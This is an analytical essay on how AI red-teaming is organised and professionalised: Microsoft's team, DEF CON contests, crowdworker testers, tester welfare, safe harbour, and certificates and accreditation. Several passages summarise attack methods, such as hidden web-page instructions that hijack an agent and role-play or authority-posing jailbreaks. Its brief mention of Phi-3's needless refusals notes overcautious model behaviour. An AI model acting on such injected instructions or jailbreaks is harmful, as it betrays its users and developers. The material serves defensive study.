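The red team identifies risks and the product teams fix them. Westerhoff compares her team to a car's indicator light and the product developers to the mechanic. In one operation described by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the testers found that a service that used AI to process video relied on an out-of-date software component, through which an attacker could reach Microsoft's internal systems. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network.

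That was a conventional security flaw, which is usually easy to reproduce and to rank by severity. Harmful content is harder to prove. If a chatbot gives one bad answer, testers may not know why, how often it would happen again, or whether colleagues will agree that the answer was harmful. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team sent each prompt 50 times, using phrases such as "a secretary" and "a boss", and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A product manager can dispute such findings more easily than a network security flaw. Microsoft has since published a severity scale that covers both security flaws and harmful content, which should reduce such disputes.

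Only one of the five case studies in the 2025 paper, the one about video software, describes a repair. The paper gives no totals for findings, repairs or postponed launches, so readers can't tell how often product teams act on the red team's findings. Publishing those totals would not reveal how to attack a product.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* introduces RAMPART, software that turns a red-team finding into a test that developers can rerun whenever a system changes. Rerunning the test can show whether an update has brought back a previously fixed weakness.

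Microsoft divided the work differently for Copilot Cowork, a recent agent that can send emails and manage calendars for office workers. The red team helped the Sensitive Uses reviewers identify the main risks, including hidden instructions in web pages that could hijack the agent. Cowork's developers then ran the evaluations described in Microsoft's report and added safeguards, such as asking the user to approve certain actions. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no figures for Cowork. Outsiders therefore know less about this test than about the one on Phi-3 two years earlier, even though an agent with access to someone's email can do more damage.

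### Deadlines and defenders

People who test for other employers have described how organisational pressure affects this work. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China. Five were in-house red-teamers, three were engineers who red-teamed on top of another job, and one was a product manager. Two worked for outsourcing firms, five were university researchers, and one was an outside expert who had tested a government chatbot. More than half had less than a year's experience.

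Testing mostly came late. Eleven interviewees described work that began only after the software had been built, and four mentioned testing just before release. By then, a problem with the basic design could mean expensive rework and a missed deadline. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders, known as the "blue team", win. Another tester's group found that it could break into the system behind a weather-prediction product and interrupt its sensors. Managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, and the defenders had no way to repair the fault.

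The scope of testing was often narrow as well. A red-teamer at a social media company worked from a list of forbidden keywords. The list was divided among four colleagues, who discussed only the words assigned to them. The expert on the government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand terms and prompted the chatbot to see whether it would repeat them. A tester at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant firm in the industry rather than the least, since regulators would then be unlikely to single it out.

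The defenders often had more people and more seniority. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and on another the red team was four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal help to staff who spent their days looking at disturbing material. At one of them, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women because they thought women were less likely to quit.

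These interviews show how testing can go wrong but not how often. The interviewees were few and inexperienced, Ren and colleagues recruited them partly through other interviewees' contacts, and the keyword lists reflect Chinese regulation. The two most striking stories, about the hint on the fifth day and the weather product, came from the testers at outsourcing firms. Hiring outsiders evidently does not remove the pressure, because a client can be as unwilling as an employer to hear bad news.

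Microsoft's arrangements avoid some of these problems. Its red team is separate from the product teams, has its own researchers and tools, and reports its findings to top executives, so a product manager would find it harder to suppress a serious one. Phi-3 went through several rounds of repair before release, whereas many of Ren and colleagues' interviewees had one late chance. But Microsoft's executives also want products to launch, and the evidence that they listen to the red team comes from Microsoft. There is no comparable interview study of the team by researchers the company doesn't employ.

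### What insiders can and cannot do

The main argument for in-house testing is access. Insiders can attack a product months before the public sees it, ask the engineers how it works, and try again after each repair. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have taken part in the Phi-3 cycle, because the versions that most needed testing were never released. Insiders also know which other software a model connects to. In one operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues combined several weaknesses in this software to extract private user data, an attack that a test of the model alone would have missed.

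Knowing a system well makes testers more predictable, according to one researcher whom Ren and colleagues interviewed, because testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults that follow from the training. Microsoft seems to accept a version of this point. In July 2026 it announced an External Red Team Alliance, with gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and a network of specialists who can join its operations. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that some serious failures require knowledge of a field, language or region that no single internal team has.

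The gifts come without conditions, so the laboratories can study what they like. The only gift with a published figure is small. Emily Tseng's laboratory at the University of Washington received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026). That might pay for part of a student's year but would not support a rival to the red team.

A more serious objection to in-house testing is that the employer controls what the public learns. The acknowledgements in the 100-products paper thank Microsoft's "thought leadership team" for helping to make its publication possible. A company is unlikely to approve a paper that lists dangerous faults it knowingly left in its products. Nothing in the paper suggests that the testers are dishonest, but readers see only the findings Microsoft is willing to share. If an executive overruled the team, no professional body would hear the testers' complaint or protect their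 careers. Microsoft says it has updated its whistleblowing policy to cover concerns about AI, but such complaints still go to the employer first.

Other developers pose the same difficulty. Feffer and colleagues had to rely on public reports for their six cases, and the companies had not disclosed all of their methods. The reports also cover models the companies have long since replaced, so they are a poor basis for ranking the in-house teams at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against Microsoft's. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI may give a view of this work that does not come from the companies themselves.

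Microsoft no longer argues that developers' own testing is enough. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for a system that combines this testing with independent assessment, and for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also urges governments to build on standards and practices already emerging in industry, and many of those practices come from teams like Microsoft's.

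### How one company's methods spread

PyRIT contains ready-made prompts, automated attack strategies and programs that score the replies. A new team that adopts it saves months of work and starts from Microsoft's idea of what an attack looks like. The code is open, so the team can add its own attacks, but a small team with a deadline may not have time. Microsoft also publishes a guide to setting up an AI red team and offers developers on its cloud platform an AI Red Teaming Agent that uses many of its own red team's methods.

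The tools are useful and free for other testers. The risk is the kind of imitation that DiMaggio and Powell described. Microsoft's own social scientists found serious flaws in commonly used red-teaming metrics and in tests where one AI system judges another, and concluded that such methods can give unreliable results about safety. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer their scheme for describing attacks as a step towards a common language. But they warn that such frameworks are often too restrictive, and they invite other teams to take only the parts they need.

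The team also trains people who work elsewhere. Its Black Hat course covers ordinary software flaws, weaknesses specific to AI, and harmful content. Students examine real vulnerabilities that the team found in Microsoft's products, which few other teachers could offer. Those who complete the course receive a certificate they can show employers. Black Hat mentions no exam, whereas the certificates that independent bodies now sell require one. Black Hat dates its certificate to April 2025 and sets no expiry date, which is odd for a subject in which the team itself has had to learn about agents and memory attacks since then.

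A third of the syllabus covers harmful content, so the course does not support the fear that formal training will reduce red-teaming to hacking. However, it places the work firmly within computer security. Linguists and social workers can still join a red team, but as members of a security team. Westerhoff says that the field is extending security to cover AI: "We aren't creating an entirely new industry of AI security". In Abbott's terms, this is a claim to jurisdiction, made by an employer with the tools and training to support it.

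Governments are starting to draw on the same methods. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes an agreement under which the company and the US government's testing centre will jointly develop frameworks, datasets and procedures for adversarial tests, building in part on the red team's research into compromised models. The government gains knowledge that it would struggle to develop alone. But if it later requires such tests by law, Microsoft will have helped write the method officials use to judge its models, and the official test could also miss a harm that the company's red team has overlooked.

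## Volunteers and contract workers who test AI

Salaried teams such as Microsoft's are only part of the workforce that tests AI. Zhang and colleagues describe three other groups: contractors whom outsourcing firms pay by the hour or task, gig workers who pick up single tasks on platforms such as MTurk and Prolific, and volunteers. Much of their work is the same as a salaried red-teamer's, but it is less clear what place they will have if red-teaming becomes a profession.

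### The public contest at DEF CON

In August 2023, people at DEF CON, a large computer security conference in Las Vegas, could take turns attacking a chatbot. Mislove (2023) called this the first public red-teaming event of its kind in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a post for the White House science office. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, organised the event with two non-profits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, supplied models, and the data company Scale AI built the testing platform. The National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, supported the event, and the organisers thanked the White House science office for its sponsorship.

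The organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), reports 2,244 participants over two and a half days. About 2,500 people lined up on the first day. SeedAI and its partners sponsored students who would not otherwise have come, and 220 community college students took part. Another group brought more than 60 Black and Brown residents of Greenwood, a historic district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. Competitors did not need to write code; Michigan Public (2023) explains that they attacked with words, and mentions a student from Long Beach who went to the conference just for the contest.

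Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible. The challenges included getting a model to make a calculation error, invent an ocean or a mountain range, spread false political information, or describe one group of people as less valuable than another. They followed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House list of principles. Independent judges reviewed the accepted submissions and awarded points. The top three scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500, donated by NVIDIA, whose own model was among those tested. A Stanford computer science student who specialised in AI won first place.

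The developers also helped decide what people would look for. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence said her organisation had led the design of the challenges "in equal partnership with the LLM companies", the White House and civil society groups. The contest let in far more people than any in-house team would, but they mostly worked from the resulting list of challenges.

### What the results could and could not tell

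The organisers published their findings in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary. The most successful attacks were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompt engineering. Asking a model to play a role or write a story often worked, and so did posing as an authority on the subject. Attempts to make a model do faulty maths succeeded 76% of the time, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*.

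A more useful finding was that users who don't intend to manipulate a chatbot may still lead it to give the answer they would like to hear, without realising it. They often tell it their preferences or personal circumstances to give it context, much as a hacker might to manipulate it. The organisers also found that the models did not push users who typed aggressive messages towards more extreme views. Most replies were about as harmful as the messages they answered, and could still reinforce what the user already believed.

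The results were a poor basis for comparing developers because the data did not show which company's model produced each reply. The models also differed in kind. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra safeguards. The report's five authors included employees of Cohere and Google. They describe their analysis as independent, but all the partners, including the companies, received the report for review before publication.

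CyberScoop concluded that the contest had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems and that building a red-teaming industry would not be easy. Scoring is part of the difficulty, because awarding a point when a model gets a sum wrong does little to show how often it makes such errors in ordinary use or whether they would harm anyone.

### Who gets to take part

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, is the fullest study of public red-teaming. It was published by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a non-profit. The researchers interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three events: the DEF CON contest, a test of chatbots' answers about elections, and a workshop in Greenwood. They found interviewees through their own networks and then through the interviewees' contacts,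 and did not aim for a representative sample. They spoke to all but one of the interviewees between August and December 2023, so the report describes an early stage of the work. ARVA was a partner in the DEF CON contest, though the report does not promote the contest.

Students had mixed feelings about DEF CON. One, whom the report calls Amari, thought letting more people try the models would make them safer, and wished more of the Black community had known about the event. Another, Zuri, liked the idea of shifting power towards communities but suspected the companies were "just harvesting data". A participant at the Greenwood workshop, who compared it to giving caviar to a baby, thought most people in the room were beginners and needed a gentler start.

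An expert in AI risk management had the opposite complaint. The expert said that penetration testers need training, but AI companies and their contractors seemed to recruit almost anyone, and nobody asked whether their findings were valid. A responsible-AI specialist who had done red-teaming for his company saw a problem with the list of challenges because, although lists help beginners, people who have one tend to rely on it and report more examples of what it already contains.

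Singh and colleagues' interviewees wanted three kinds of expertise on a red team. People with AI expertise know how models work and where they tend to break. Domain experts, such as doctors, can tell when an answer in their own field is wrong. Cultural expertise comes from belonging to a group and knowing what its members would find offensive or false. A cultural test can be as simple as asking a model about one's home town. A student from a small Indian town did this and got only a general reply. In Greenwood, a model could not answer a participant's questions about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir.

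Companies have a financial reason to look for cultural expertise among volunteers and gig workers, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than engineers or doctors. Community events usually take place after the developer has built the system. Singh and colleagues object that participants can then only find faults in it and cannot ask for a different one.

### Contracts, piecework and silence

In 2022, a year before DEF CON, Anthropic paid crowdworkers by the task to make a model behave badly and let them decide what counted as harmful. Such open instructions can reveal harms the developer has not thought of, and they avoid imposing its values on people hired for their different perspectives. But workers earned more by finishing more tasks, so some found a template that worked and kept changing a word or two, with little thought for whether the results were useful. People who live on low-paid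 tasks have to work quickly, and this payment rule made the easiest failures the most rewarding to look for.

AI developers hire specialists on contract. OpenAI set up a Red Teaming Network in September 2023 to bring in outside experts from various fields. An academic who had worked for several developers told Singh and colleagues that the arrangement suited her because she learned something from each model and did not need the money to live on. She recognised that it was different for people who relied on the income, because the work was temporary and came without benefits.

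Contracts usually require confidentiality. Contract testers often decided not to tell the company that hired them about a safety problem, so that they could write about it later without breaking their agreement. Developers presumably did not intend this effect. Testers who did report problems rarely learned what happened next. One had heard that the developer might use the team's prompts to update its safety filters, but could not tell whether it had.

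One academic interviewed suggested paying red-teamers with a mix of government and charitable money, which would stop developers from controlling their income. The funding alone would not give red-teamers access to unreleased models, and developers consider confidentiality a condition of that access.

Singh and colleagues' list of interviewees includes industry staff, academics, students and contracted experts, but nobody described as a crowdworker. The report's claims about the motives of people paid by the task come from companies' research, journalism and people in more senior positions.

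### Prizes and bounties

AI testing has followed the same route as computer security, but more quickly. Until about 2010, companies were more likely to threaten hackers than to thank them. Google, Facebook and others then began to pay bounties to hackers who reported flaws. Hackers could now earn money legally from their skill, but as gig workers without job security.

DEF CON's second contest, in 2024, focused on the process of reporting flaws, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Participants tested one model with Inspect, free software from the UK's AI Safety Institute. A single bad answer was no longer enough, because they had to find flaws that the model's documentation had missed and support them with statistics.

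Farley writes in *GRT2 Review* that one class of flaw was worth $500 and that a report needed at least 20 different prompts, preferably many more. Farley ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the report at three in the morning. Such a report is much better evidence than a screenshot of one successful attack, because a developer can rerun the prompts and see how often the model fails. But to produce one, participants need to be comfortable with programming tools and have a good deal of spare time.

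The stricter format narrowed the contest's range. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by the winner of the prize for best single submission, reports that the contest accepted only English because the judges had struggled with other languages. Pessimists about professionalization expect exams to restrict testing to what the judges can assess, but this happened at an event that had no exam and was open to the public.

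Prizes have since grown. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, offered $171,800 in a contest to attack AI agents. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers added money. The institute helped calibrate the automated judging, and its staff reviewed appeals by hand. Its American counterpart was a co-judge, and having government judges makes it harder for a developer to dismiss an embarrassing result.

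The prize pool is smaller than the $220,000 that a single AI red-team specialist can reportedly earn in a year, so a competition is a cheap way for a sponsor to get many people to attack a model. Competitors take a risk because they are not paid for the hours they spend on failed attacks.

Competitions produce knowledge that fixed tests miss. NIST, the US standards agency, analysed data from another Gray Swan competition and found that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. NIST's AI centre was also to receive data on competitors' strategies. Such data helps explain how determined attackers behave, particularly against models that already resist well-known attacks.

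Some sponsors choose their competitors in advance. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes a tournament between ten university teams that Amazon selected and funded. Five teams built automated attackers, and the other five built coding assistants designed to resist them. Amazon focused on automation because red-teaming with people can be "prohibitively expensive to scale". The funding makes the tournament a better deal for students than an open contest with a few prizes, but people outside research laboratories cannot enter.

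### The strain on testers

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teaming can damage testers' mental health and that employers should treat this as a matter of workplace safety. Unlike content moderators, who look at harmful material that someone else has made, red-teamers have to imagine such material, play the part of a person who wants it and coax a model into producing it. They call this work "interactional labor". They cite reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Some testers also suffer moral injury, the distress of having acted against one's own deeply held beliefs. The paper also cites earlier research in which people felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job.

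Typing messages to a program may cause testers stress even when they know it is a program. Pendse and colleagues point to an experiment that repeated Stanley Milgram's study of obedience in virtual reality. Participants gave electric shocks to a simulated woman and showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she was not real. Their reactions were weaker but still measurable when she communicated only by text.

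The paper then compares red-teaming with four older occupations and borrows protections from each:

| Occupation | What it has in common with red-teaming | Protections that testers could adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing malicious people | Routines for stepping out of the role, such as using a separate computer profile for attacks; talking with colleagues about how the role felt |
| Mental health professionals | Thinking constantly about how people come to harm | A varied caseload; seeing one's work as part of a wider effort |
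| Conflict photographers | Documenting disturbing scenes | A personal plan for spotting early signs of strain and limiting exposure; staff who know the work and can direct people to help |
| Content moderators | Reviewing such material repeatedly | Smaller images and muted sound; a peer support programme that pays current and former content moderators to help testers; news of what their work has improved |

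Many of these measures cost little, but contract workers may never receive them. They often lack employer health insurance, and confidentiality agreements make it risky to complain in public. Pendse and colleagues suggest a cross-company body, modelled on the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, to negotiate recovery time, set standards of care and help contractors get health insurance. They think its conferences could help make red-teaming a distinct profession. Unlike the reasons for professionalizing that Larson described, the main aim here would be to protect workers from their employers, although a union can also keep people out. Actors qualify for the union's health insurance by earning roughly $27,540 or working more than 106 days. A similar threshold would help regular contractors but exclude someone who tests models for three weeks a year.

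The paper relies on analogy and contains no new data, so it cannot show how common these injuries are or whether the remedies work for red-teamers. Some of the evidence it cites is more reassuring, such as the finding that Anthropic's crowdworkers felt positive about their tasks. A study of content moderators found less distress among those who talked to colleagues, but no significant link between distress and the use of mental health services. Pendse and colleagues call for empirical research, including on whether better care also makes red-teamers more inventive, which would give employers a self-interested reason to provide it.

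### Amateurs and specialists

A professional title would probably suit a security engineer who attacks models full time better than a crowdworker who writes the same kind of prompt for a few dollars, an election official who tests a chatbot for a day, or a student who asks one about her home town. Some security specialists already object to calling tests of fairness or ethics red-teaming. If their definition prevails and buyers want only the work of titled red-teamers, developers would have less reason to listen when these other testers find failures.

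There is a strong case for using trained staff when the material is dangerous. A contest with thousands of participants is a bad way to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because few participants could judge the answer and a correct one should not circulate. Anthropic has also found that community red-teaming tends to identify general types of harm without making clear who might cause the most serious kinds, or how. Somebody also has to establish how often a failure happens, since "you cannot make a policy on one example", as one of Singh and colleagues' interviewees put it.

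The case for open participation is strongest early on, before anyone knows what to measure. A specialist who has never heard of Oscarville will not notice that a model lacks information about it, however good the specialist is at statistics. Training specialists can't easily make up for this, because the knowledge they lack is local and there is no limit to it.

Openness and repeatability are also easier to combine than the two DEF CON contests suggest. The organisers of the election test that Singh and colleagues observed brought in state and local election officials along with AI and election experts. The participants saw five models' answers to the same question side by side and rated them for accuracy, bias, completeness and harmfulness. The officials needed no skill in attacking software, and the answers could be compared because every model got the same questions. Somebody does have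 to pay for organising such a test and invite the right people.

Developers can't measure and repair every reported problem at once, so they have to choose which to work on first. If only professionals make that choice, an amateur's finding may be recorded in a dataset and never addressed. Public participation would have more influence if some of the people who find problems also helped choose which ones the developer works on next.

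### Testing without an invitation

Unlike contestants and contractors, a researcher who looks for faults in a model through an ordinary account may not have permission to do so. According to Singh and colleagues, US law did not protect people who tested models in good faith as of early 2025. A developer could suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service, and a suspension alone can end a study halfway through.

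Researchers have asked for a safe harbour, a guarantee that people who test responsibly and follow stated rules will not be punished. In March 2024 a group of prominent researchers publicly asked OpenAI, Meta and other companies to allow independent research. Blili-Hamelin, co-lead author of *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, also co-wrote a safe harbour proposal that year.

A safe harbour for testers is difficult to design mainly because a good-faith tester and a criminal may type exactly the same words. It therefore needs conditions that a criminal would not meet. One model is coordinated disclosure, used in computer security, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the owner first and allows time for a repair before making it public. This fits AI imperfectly because a software company can often fix a flaw permanently with a patch, whereas an AI developer may only be able to make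 a model's bad behaviour rarer. The waiting period could then end with the flaw still there, and the researcher would have to decide whether publishing it would warn users or mainly help attackers.

Developers offer outsiders several ways to take part, but each has limits. Users can press a button to report a bad answer, though they seldom learn whether it changed anything. Experts can join a company's network if it accepts them, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Contestants can attack the models that a sponsor has entered, looking for the failures that earn points. A researcher with no contract can choose any harm to test for and publish the results without asking permission. This is the most independent kind of testing, but it also carries the greatest risk of losing an account or being sued.

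## Certificates for testers and CREST's accreditation of firms

Employers and clients often cannot judge an AI red-teamer's skill for themselves. Individuals can now take an exam to demonstrate their skill, and firms can apply for accreditation from CREST, a non-profit body that sets standards for cybersecurity companies. Both credentials are modelled on those that penetration testers have had for about twenty years.

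### Three exams for individuals

The training company Learn Prompting offers the exam with the narrowest syllabus. Its *AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)* describes a 24-hour online exam on real AI systems. The exam covers prompt injection (getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions, often by hiding them in something it reads), jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and defences against both. The clock runs continuously once a candidate starts.

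Hack The Box, a company that runs practice environments for hackers, launched its Certified Offensive AI Expert exam, or COAE, on 2 April. *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (Hack The Box, 2026) describes a seven-day practical test in which candidates attack the AI systems of a simulated company. Google helped develop the twelve-module course that leads up to the exam, so a frontier developer has helped train people who may later test its products.

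ISC2, a non-profit association with more than 265,000 certified members and associates, is best known for the CISSP, a general certificate for experienced security staff. In July, ISC2's *Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard* (2026) announced a new AI security certificate. According to Poireault's *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (2026), it should go on sale in the first quarter of 2027, though it did not yet have a name in late October.

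In the table, "not stated" means that the issuer's description or announcement leaves the information out.

| | AIRTP+ | COAE | ISC2's AI security certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Learn Prompting | Hack The Box | ISC2 |
| Price | $299 for one attempt; $1,199 for a recorded course and two attempts | Not stated; the voucher comes with an annual subscription | Not stated |
| Format | Practical challenges and questions, online | Practical attack on a simulated company | Not stated; a pilot exam comes first |
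| Length | 24 hours | 7 days | Not stated |
| Syllabus | Prompt injection, jailbreaking, defences | Attacks on machine learning and language models, corrupted training data, the surrounding software, privacy, defence | AI concepts; governance and ethics; data and privacy; secure design; operations and incident response; threats, testing and lifecycle management |
| Entry requirements | None stated | None stated | Four years' paid full-time experience in cybersecurity or AI-related fields, including two in cybersecurity; or one of six existing ISC2 certificates |
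| Expiry | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A practical exam is harder to bluff through than a multiple-choice one because the candidate has to make an attack work. Learn Prompting also tells candidates to be ready to explain a finding clearly enough for someone else to reproduce it, and to consider which legitimate uses a defence might affect. Considering those uses would help testers catch needless refusals like Phi-3's.

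But neither practical exam lists discrimination, bad medical advice or the treatment of users in distress among its subjects. Learn Prompting calls a successful candidate an "AI Red Teaming Professional", and Hack The Box calls its course the "AI Red Teamer" path. An employer who relies on these titles may assume that the holder has shown competence in all of red-teaming, when the exam covered only the part that resembles hacking.

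Both companies also sell the course that prepares people for their exam, which gives them a reason to test what they already teach. Learn Prompting's course includes a guest lecture by Richard Lundeen, who has worked with PyRIT, Microsoft's attack software. Some of what candidates learn may therefore come from Microsoft's in-house team, which other companies already imitate.

In its 2013 study of cybersecurity, the National Research Council distinguished certificates from certifications. A certificate shows that someone learned the content of a course, and it generally does not expire. A certification is based on a study of what predicts success in the job, must be renewed, and can be withdrawn for unethical behavior. Learn Prompting and Hack The Box both use the word "certification", but neither mentions renewal or withdrawal, so their credentials look more like certificates by the Council's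 definitions. Someone who passes in 2026 could presumably still display the credential in 2031, even if AI systems have changed by then.

The market for AI security certificates is already crowded. CompTIA, which certifies IT workers, launched its SecAI+ exam in February, and *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) also lists exams from ISACA, GIAC and the IAPP. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?*, the exam has 90 questions for security managers, and 31% of it covers governance and running a security programme. Holders must renew the AAISM every three years, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*.

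### How ISC2 decides what to examine

An examining body could simply ask a few experts what a competent person should know. ISC2 uses a longer procedure, which is common among established certifiers:

1. **Job task analysis.** Practitioners fill in surveys about the tasks they perform and the knowledge and skills these require. About 10,000 volunteers took part.
2. **Exam outline.** ISC2 turns the results into a list of subjects. It presented the six in the table above on 26 October.
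3. **Writing questions.** Volunteers attend workshops at which they draft questions for each subject.
4. **Pilot.** ISC2 asked for 3,000 volunteers to sit a trial version in December 2026.
5. **Launch.** If the pilot goes well, the exam goes on sale.

ISC2 also published an outline and ran a pilot for its entry-level certificate, when it still spelled its name (ISC)².

A pilot of this size lets examiners discard bad questions. If experienced people do no better than beginners on a question, it is probably ambiguous or trivial. Examiners can also check whether one group of candidates struggles with a question for an irrelevant reason, such as its wording, and use the scores to help set a pass mark. Casey Marks, ISC2's chief operating officer, said the pilot would show whether the exam measures competence "reliably, fairly and defensibly". But the pilot compares candidates' answers with one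 another and not with their work, so an exam can meet all three standards and still fail to predict who will find a serious fault in an unfamiliar system.

The surveys also favor existing practice because they record what practitioners do now. A task that few of them perform will look unimportant even if more of them should do it. ISC2 invited both members and non-members, but it addressed the invitation to cybersecurity professionals. Scott Beale, its chief executive, said the certificate was "being built by cybersecurity professionals, for cybersecurity professionals". If hardly any of these professionals test how a model answers people who write in dialect, the surveys will not lead ISC2 to put that on the exam.

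The entry rules also favor cybersecurity experience. A CISSP holder would qualify without ever having worked with AI, but a linguist who has tested chatbots full time for ten years would still need two years in cybersecurity. ISC2 counts only paid full-time experience, so the DEF CON volunteers and crowdworkers who test models in their spare hours would not qualify either. All of this is reasonable for a certificate aimed at people who secure AI systems. Testing is only part of one of its six subjects, and ISC2 did not design it to help employers choose red-teamers.

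ISC2 is at least moving quickly, with a pilot five months after the first announcement. This reduces the risk that the questions will be out of date when candidates sit the exam. In an appeal to CISSP holders, ISC2 (2026) described the aim as a "durable foundation" that stays relevant while the technology changes. But the more the exam sticks to durable principles, the weaker a pass will be as evidence that someone can attack this year's systems.

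### Do employers want them?

ISC2 is best placed to get employers' attention. Employers often treat its existing certificates as a proxy for technical knowledge and experience, according to Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills*. ISC2 had already added AI questions to all nine of its exams, but Beale told Axios that members and employers kept asking for a separate credential. The requests are plausible, but Beale has an interest in reporting demand for a credential he is about to sell.

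There is less evidence for the other two. Hack The Box writes that AI expertise is becoming a requirement for senior red-teaming jobs, but it offers no figures, and expertise is not the same as a certificate. There seems to be no published count of job advertisements that ask for AIRTP+ or COAE. Axios has also reported that some employers warn jobseekers away from a certification "alphabet soup", which may mean they are losing patience with credentials altogether.

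There also seems to be no study of whether certificate holders test AI systems better than other people. One would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant faults in several AI systems, give holders and non-holders of similar experience the same time to look for them, and have judges score the reports without knowing who wrote them. A simpler option is open to Learn Prompting, which also runs HackAPrompt, a large competition in attacking language models. It could publish how certificate holders perform there compared with everyone else. Until somebody does this, a pass is evidence that a person could solve the examiner's problems and cared enough to pay for the attempt, which is of some use to an employer choosing between applicants it doesn't know.

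Experience in cybersecurity suggests that opinions on certificates will stay divided. Some speakers at the National Research Council's workshops said certificates had helped their careers. A few left them off their CVs because they thought certain employers would think less of them. The Council concluded that credentials were most useful to small organisations without an expert to interview candidates, though these organisations are also the least able to notice what an exam leaves out.

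### What happened in penetration testing

When a penetration tester finds few weaknesses, the client often can't tell whether the defences are good or the testing was poor. CREST, founded in 2006, addressed this by assessing testing firms. Full accreditation involves a review of a company's service delivery, information security, staff competence and governance, according to *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation* in the Journal of Cyber Policy. Newer firms can now join at a lower stage but must reach the full standard by a deadline.

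Practical exams addressed the same problem by testing individuals. The best known is the OSCP, which gives candidates about a day to break into a set of machines and then requires them to write a report. It gave self-taught hackers a way to prove themselves without a degree, and it clearly influenced the long, hands-on format of AIRTP+ and COAE. Certifying individuals competes to some extent with accrediting firms. Manticore, a company blog aimed at buyers, argues that an OSCP holder at an unaccredited firm offers less assurance than an accredited firm with documented processes, insurance and accountability. That is a sensible point about accountability, but finding vulnerabilities still depends on the individual testers, so buyers have to ask who will do the test.

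The trade probably changed most when large buyers began to rely on the credentials. The British government approved CREST to certify companies that provide services under Cyber Essentials, its scheme for helping smaller businesses with basic security, according to Security Buyer's *RandomStorm Achieves CREST Accreditation*. The Bank of England's programme of simulated attacks on financial institutions is open only to approved testing firms. UK Government Security includes a CREST certificate in the learning pathway for a senior testing role and sets chartered status as the level to reach. In the United States, the Department of Defense had made the CISSP compulsory for certain security staff by 2013. A firm that wants government or banking work has little choice but to apply for the relevant credentials, although none of these rules is a licence.

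Accreditation also became a selling point for firms that already had plenty of clients. TrustedSec (2025), an American company that advises large corporations and governments, announced its CREST accreditation and said it reinforced the company's "leadership in offensive security".

It is harder to say whether clients got better tests. Accreditation gave them a list of firms with written methods and a place to complain, and practical exams made it riskier for firms to send out testers who could only run a scanner. Both changes were probably improvements. But nobody appears to have measured whether accredited firms find more of the faults that matter, so AI testers who cite penetration testing as a success are relying mostly on the credentials' wide adoption. Larson would have pointed out that credentials can spread because they benefit sellers.

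### CREST's two AI schemes

CREST introduced two kinds of AI accreditation in the summer of 2026. The July module covers testers' use of AI, such as using a language model to search an ordinary payroll system for weaknesses. A firm that holds it might never have tested a chatbot. The August scheme covers firms that test AI systems.

CREST began with a charter of nine principles for using AI in security work, launched on 9 July. Signatories promise, among other things, to tell clients when they use AI, to disclose whether clients' data will train a model, to keep records that someone can check, and to give qualified people the final say. The charter had 73 founding signatories, about a tenth of CREST's members (Poireault, 2026, *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms*). CREST called its model "one of self-regulation" and hoped the charter would make regulation "less necessary".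 Older professions offered the state a similar bargain. Here, firms that sell security services wrote the principles, with contributions from members, and CREST's own technical committee validated them.

The module followed on 28 July and turned the promises into requirements that CREST can assess. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, describes two parts: Domain 7 of the general rules for companies, which covers how a firm governs and oversees its use of AI, and Annex B of the penetration-testing standard, which covers AI used during a test. The module is optional. Its commercial purpose is fairly plain, since 85% of the providers CREST had surveyed expected clients to demand more openness about AI.

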